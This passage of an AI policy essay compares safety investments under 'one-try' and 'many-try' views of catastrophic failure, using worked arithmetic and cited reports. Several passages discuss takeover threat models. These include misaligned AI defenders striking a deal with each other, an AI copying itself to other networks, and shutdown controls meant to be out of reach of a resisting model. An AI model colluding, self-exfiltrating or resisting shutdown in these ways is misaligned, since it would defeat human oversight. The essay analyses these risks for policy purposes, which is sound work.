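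The argument depends heavily on the fall being certain. Suppose an early fall does 1 unit of harm and a late one does 10. Chalk is then worth having if it gives the climber more than a 90% chance of never falling. The argument also assumes that an early fall ends the climb, whereas AI developers usually fix the fault after a failure and carry on. If a small failure only interrupts development, withholding safety measures to provoke one achieves little.

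People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 1975 study by Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers became more aggressive after seatbelts became compulsory, which partly offset the benefit. Researchers later found more aggressive play in youth ice hockey after leagues required helmets. A partial offset still leaves people safer, but with AI the offset could be complete. In the earlier example of ten levels of capability with a 5% risk at each, halving the risk raised the chance of getting through all ten from about 60% to 78%. If developers then felt confident enough to attempt twenty levels, the chance would fall back to about 60%.

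Developers cite test results when they release models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examines reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which all presented tests of dangerous abilities as evidence of safety. The companies usually didn't explain why results that often looked strong meant a model was safe, especially for biological and cyber threats. They also failed to draw out their models' full abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) identifies the unstated assumption in this reasoning, which is that a model probably can't do a dangerous task if testers can't get it to. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, so they should not be the main assurance of safety.

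These reports show companies using tests to justify releases, but not that any company would have held a model back if it had no tests to cite. Evidence of that would have to come from internal discussions, and outsiders have seen very little of those.

The usual reply is that development would have continued anyway. Anthropic once committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this commitment because it thought some promises made sense only if rivals matched them. One executive told Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that "competitors are blazing ahead". An employee pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. A critic replied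 in the LessWrong discussion of that piece that the old policy had read as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change.

If competition would have pushed a developer to proceed without a passed test, as the reply argues, it may also push the developer to proceed after a failed one. Tests would then do little harm by giving developers licence to proceed, but they would also do little good at a critical try, beyond prompting extra safeguards of the kind OpenAI added before it released Astra.

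A rule can also give false comfort by covering the wrong stage. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can backfire, presumably because the general developer can leave safety work to the specialist. In the model, suitable standards for both companies make the system safer and improve its performance. Testing only before release leaves a similar gap during training and internal use, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025).

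### Whether officials would overuse their powers

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials given new powers will imagine problems that call for using them. They cannot promise that nobody will abuse new authority, but they answer that most of their proposals provide information and staff instead of power over companies, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. They also argue that a well-informed government can respond to an emergency with more restraint.

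The last point fits what happened in June 2026, when export controls aimed at foreigners cut off every customer of two Anthropic models. Governments evidently don't need much capacity to restrict AI. But the episode makes political supervision look less reassuring, because Winter and Bullock count the White House among the supervisors, and part of the president's own administration imposed the controls.

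Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to keep growing, so in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they ask supporters of strong controls to say in advance where they would stop. Governments had to build the system for controlling nuclear weapons only once, but powerful digital technologies keep arriving, and each could justify new powers. The history they cite is mixed. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online, but the eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. After terrorists began using dynamite, however, the American government expanded its surveillance, and the public accepted it.

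Some people who want the option to slow AI down share this concern. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter but hoped the resulting instruments would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed, reasoning that having a plan would be better than panicking.

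Overusing restrictions matters more if failures are recoverable. Suppose a needless restriction does 2 units of harm, and a necessary one prevents 1,000 units at a critical try and 20 otherwise. Someone with the one-try view could accept up to 500 needless restrictions for each necessary one, while someone with the many-try view could accept only ten. But needless restrictions can also make officials hesitate later. If each one made them 10% less likely to act when it mattered, five would cut that likelihood by about 41%. Even someone who expects only one chance therefore has reason to want a high standard of evidence for small cases.

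### Competition for people and money

A shared project may hire the researchers whom a specialised project needs. For someone with the one-try view, the greatest loss might be theoretical work on aligning systems far more capable than people. For someone with the many-try view, it might be recovery planning, such as working out how a hospital would run if its AI supplier had to shut down.

Suppose the earlier tool worth (6, 4) drew away people whose work would have been worth 3 under the one-try view. Its net value would be (3, 4). By the earlier condition for preferring a shared tool to a split, it would score 3/10 + 4/6, or about 0.97, so a funder would do better to buy the specialist projects.

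There is little direct data on this question. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, while the AI Futures Project estimates that all companies combined had about 125 alignment researchers. It assumed that companies employed a quarter of the 500 alignment researchers that another source had projected worldwide by 2025.

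Kokotajlo and his colleagues were responding to Kapoor and Narayanan, whose 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute complained that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects questions such as how attackers actually use AI. The two sides disagree partly about whether research on bias is safety research. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) says it should count as safety research, and wants the field to focus on harm that AI already does to marginalised people. None of this settles whether shared tools crowd out specialised work, because the figures count people and papers, not money, and don't separate shared projects from specialised ones.

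Funders may also create the problem through what they ask for. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that researchers have an incentive to label work as safety research when it mainly improves AI's capabilities, because grantmakers like to fund safety. A funder who wanted only projects that suited both views would give applicants a similar reason to describe every project that way. Researchers could then neglect unfashionable questions. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that researchers had done particularly little work on "passive" loss of control, where people lose control even though AI systems do not actively resist them.

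Shared projects can also help specialised ones. A testing laboratory trains people who may later work on harder alignment problems, and theorists can learn from its experiments which assumptions are wrong. Before paying for a large project, a funder could ask the people the project would hire what they would otherwise work on.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Training from human feedback, which Christiano helped invent, began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical of alignment as a defence against misuse, say it has been instrumental in the commercial deployment of language models.

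*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) and *Safetywashing* propose similar remedies. *X-Risk Analysis* recommends that researchers report how their work affects both safety and general capabilities, and avoid work that advances both. *Safetywashing* proposes that developers claim a safety improvement only if safety has improved more than it would have from progress in capabilities alone.

The five investments probably differ a lot in this respect. Interpretability can show developers why a product makes mistakes, and a hard test gives them a target to train towards. Developers learn very little about building stronger models from a chip registry or a shutdown drill. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect for any of the five, so this ranking is a guess.

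Some arithmetic shows how large the effect would have to be. In the earlier example, the risk at a critical try is 40% and each year of preparation halves it. A research project that cut the risk by a fifth but brought the try forward by six months would raise it to about 45%:

0.4 × 0.8 × 2^0.5 ≈ 0.45.

The project would break even if it brought the critical try forward by just under four months. If halving the risk took twenty years of preparation, the break-even point would be more than six years. People who expect to use the remaining time well, such as Christiano and Marks, should therefore worry more about this effect than people who expect to achieve little in it. For those who don't expect a critical try at all, safety research that also improves products is mostly a bonus.

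### Resilience compared with restriction

In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience as the best policy for an uncertain future. They sort its measures into four groups and describe three as "no regret". These cover measures such as supporting a free press, hiring technical experts in government, setting up early warning systems and helping defenders adopt AI. The fourth group includes releasing models openly, making AI widely available for defence and having several competing regulators. They admit that the measures in this group might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously and change course if AI developed differently from what they expect.

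Computer security shows how resilience is meant to work. Automated tools that anyone can download have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders used the same tools, had better access to their own systems, and paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that the next transition will be painless. Teenagers once took down major shopping sites and search engines, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. The Hugging Face breach offers some support for their approach. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

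The same reasoning applies to biology. Someone who gets instructions for a pathogen from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make custom DNA can screen orders, which helps whether or not the customer used AI.

People with the one-try view accept that such measures stop ordinary attackers but doubt that they would stop a superintelligence. Suppose nine out of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders. A criminal who picks a supplier at random has a 90% chance of being screened, but an opponent that can find out which supplier doesn't screen will get through every time. The AI Futures Project compares this to the difference between protecting yourself from spammers and from a national intelligence service. It also points out that AI defenders are no help if they are misaligned too. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese systems that are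 supposed to defend against each other strike a deal instead.

Still, resilience has some value at a critical try. The AI Futures Project regards control measures as invaluable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time to find better solutions. Secure networks would make it harder for an AI system to copy itself elsewhere, so it might need to be more capable before it could take over. That would postpone the critical try, even if it did not make the eventual outcome any safer.

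Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting who may build powerful models would be hard to enforce at a single chokepoint and would also create new risks. If only a few companies may build these models, many products will depend on the same ones and share their weaknesses. In the 2000s, attackers exploited this kind of uniformity with worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only staff at the few permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Developers might also give models more autonomy and more personal data to help them judge whether requests are safe, which would make the models more dangerous if they failed.

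The AI Futures Project replies that few if any safety groups want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. Most serious proposals restrict the companies themselves or rely on treaties between countries, and it thinks these approaches would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It also doubts that a more scattered industry would help a government respond to surprises. In finance, for example, officials who suddenly needed to tighten sanctions on terrorists would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

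The two views directly conflict on fewer policies than the argument between their supporters suggests. Screening DNA orders doesn't interfere with a limit on the largest training runs, and a government could pay for both. The conflict is mainly over how many developers should have powerful models and whether to publish model weights, because nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. Hardening networks and screening DNA orders are therefore good shared investments, though they are worth more if failures are recoverable. Open release and a long halt are not shared investments, because the first relies on the many-try view and the second on the one-try view.

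### What each view needs from each tool

For the five main investments, a funder can buy the common part first and then decide how much to spend on each specialised form.

| Tool | Form that serves the one-try view | Form that serves the many-try view | Part common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing facilities | Tests during training and before internal use, with tasks beyond current models | Searches for flaws in released products, and repeated tests of safeguards | Secure isolation, skilled testers and access to models |
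| Interpretability | Audits for concealed aims, with trials of whether the methods carry over to stronger models | Probes that monitor products, and investigations of strange answers | Access to activations, and trials on models with known faults |
| Compute governance | Verified limits on the largest clusters and on research computing | Records that help trace incidents and enforce the law | Chip registries, location checks and verification equipment |
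| Shutdown and rollback | Power to halt every copy, including unreleased models, with controls that a resisting model cannot reach | Account blocks, rollback to earlier versions and backup services | A full list of running copies, reliable logs and regular drills |
| Trained staff | Assessors inside the companies, with direct access to senior officials | Investigators who find the causes of incidents and improve the rules | Competitive pay, current technical knowledge and an expert on duty at all hours |
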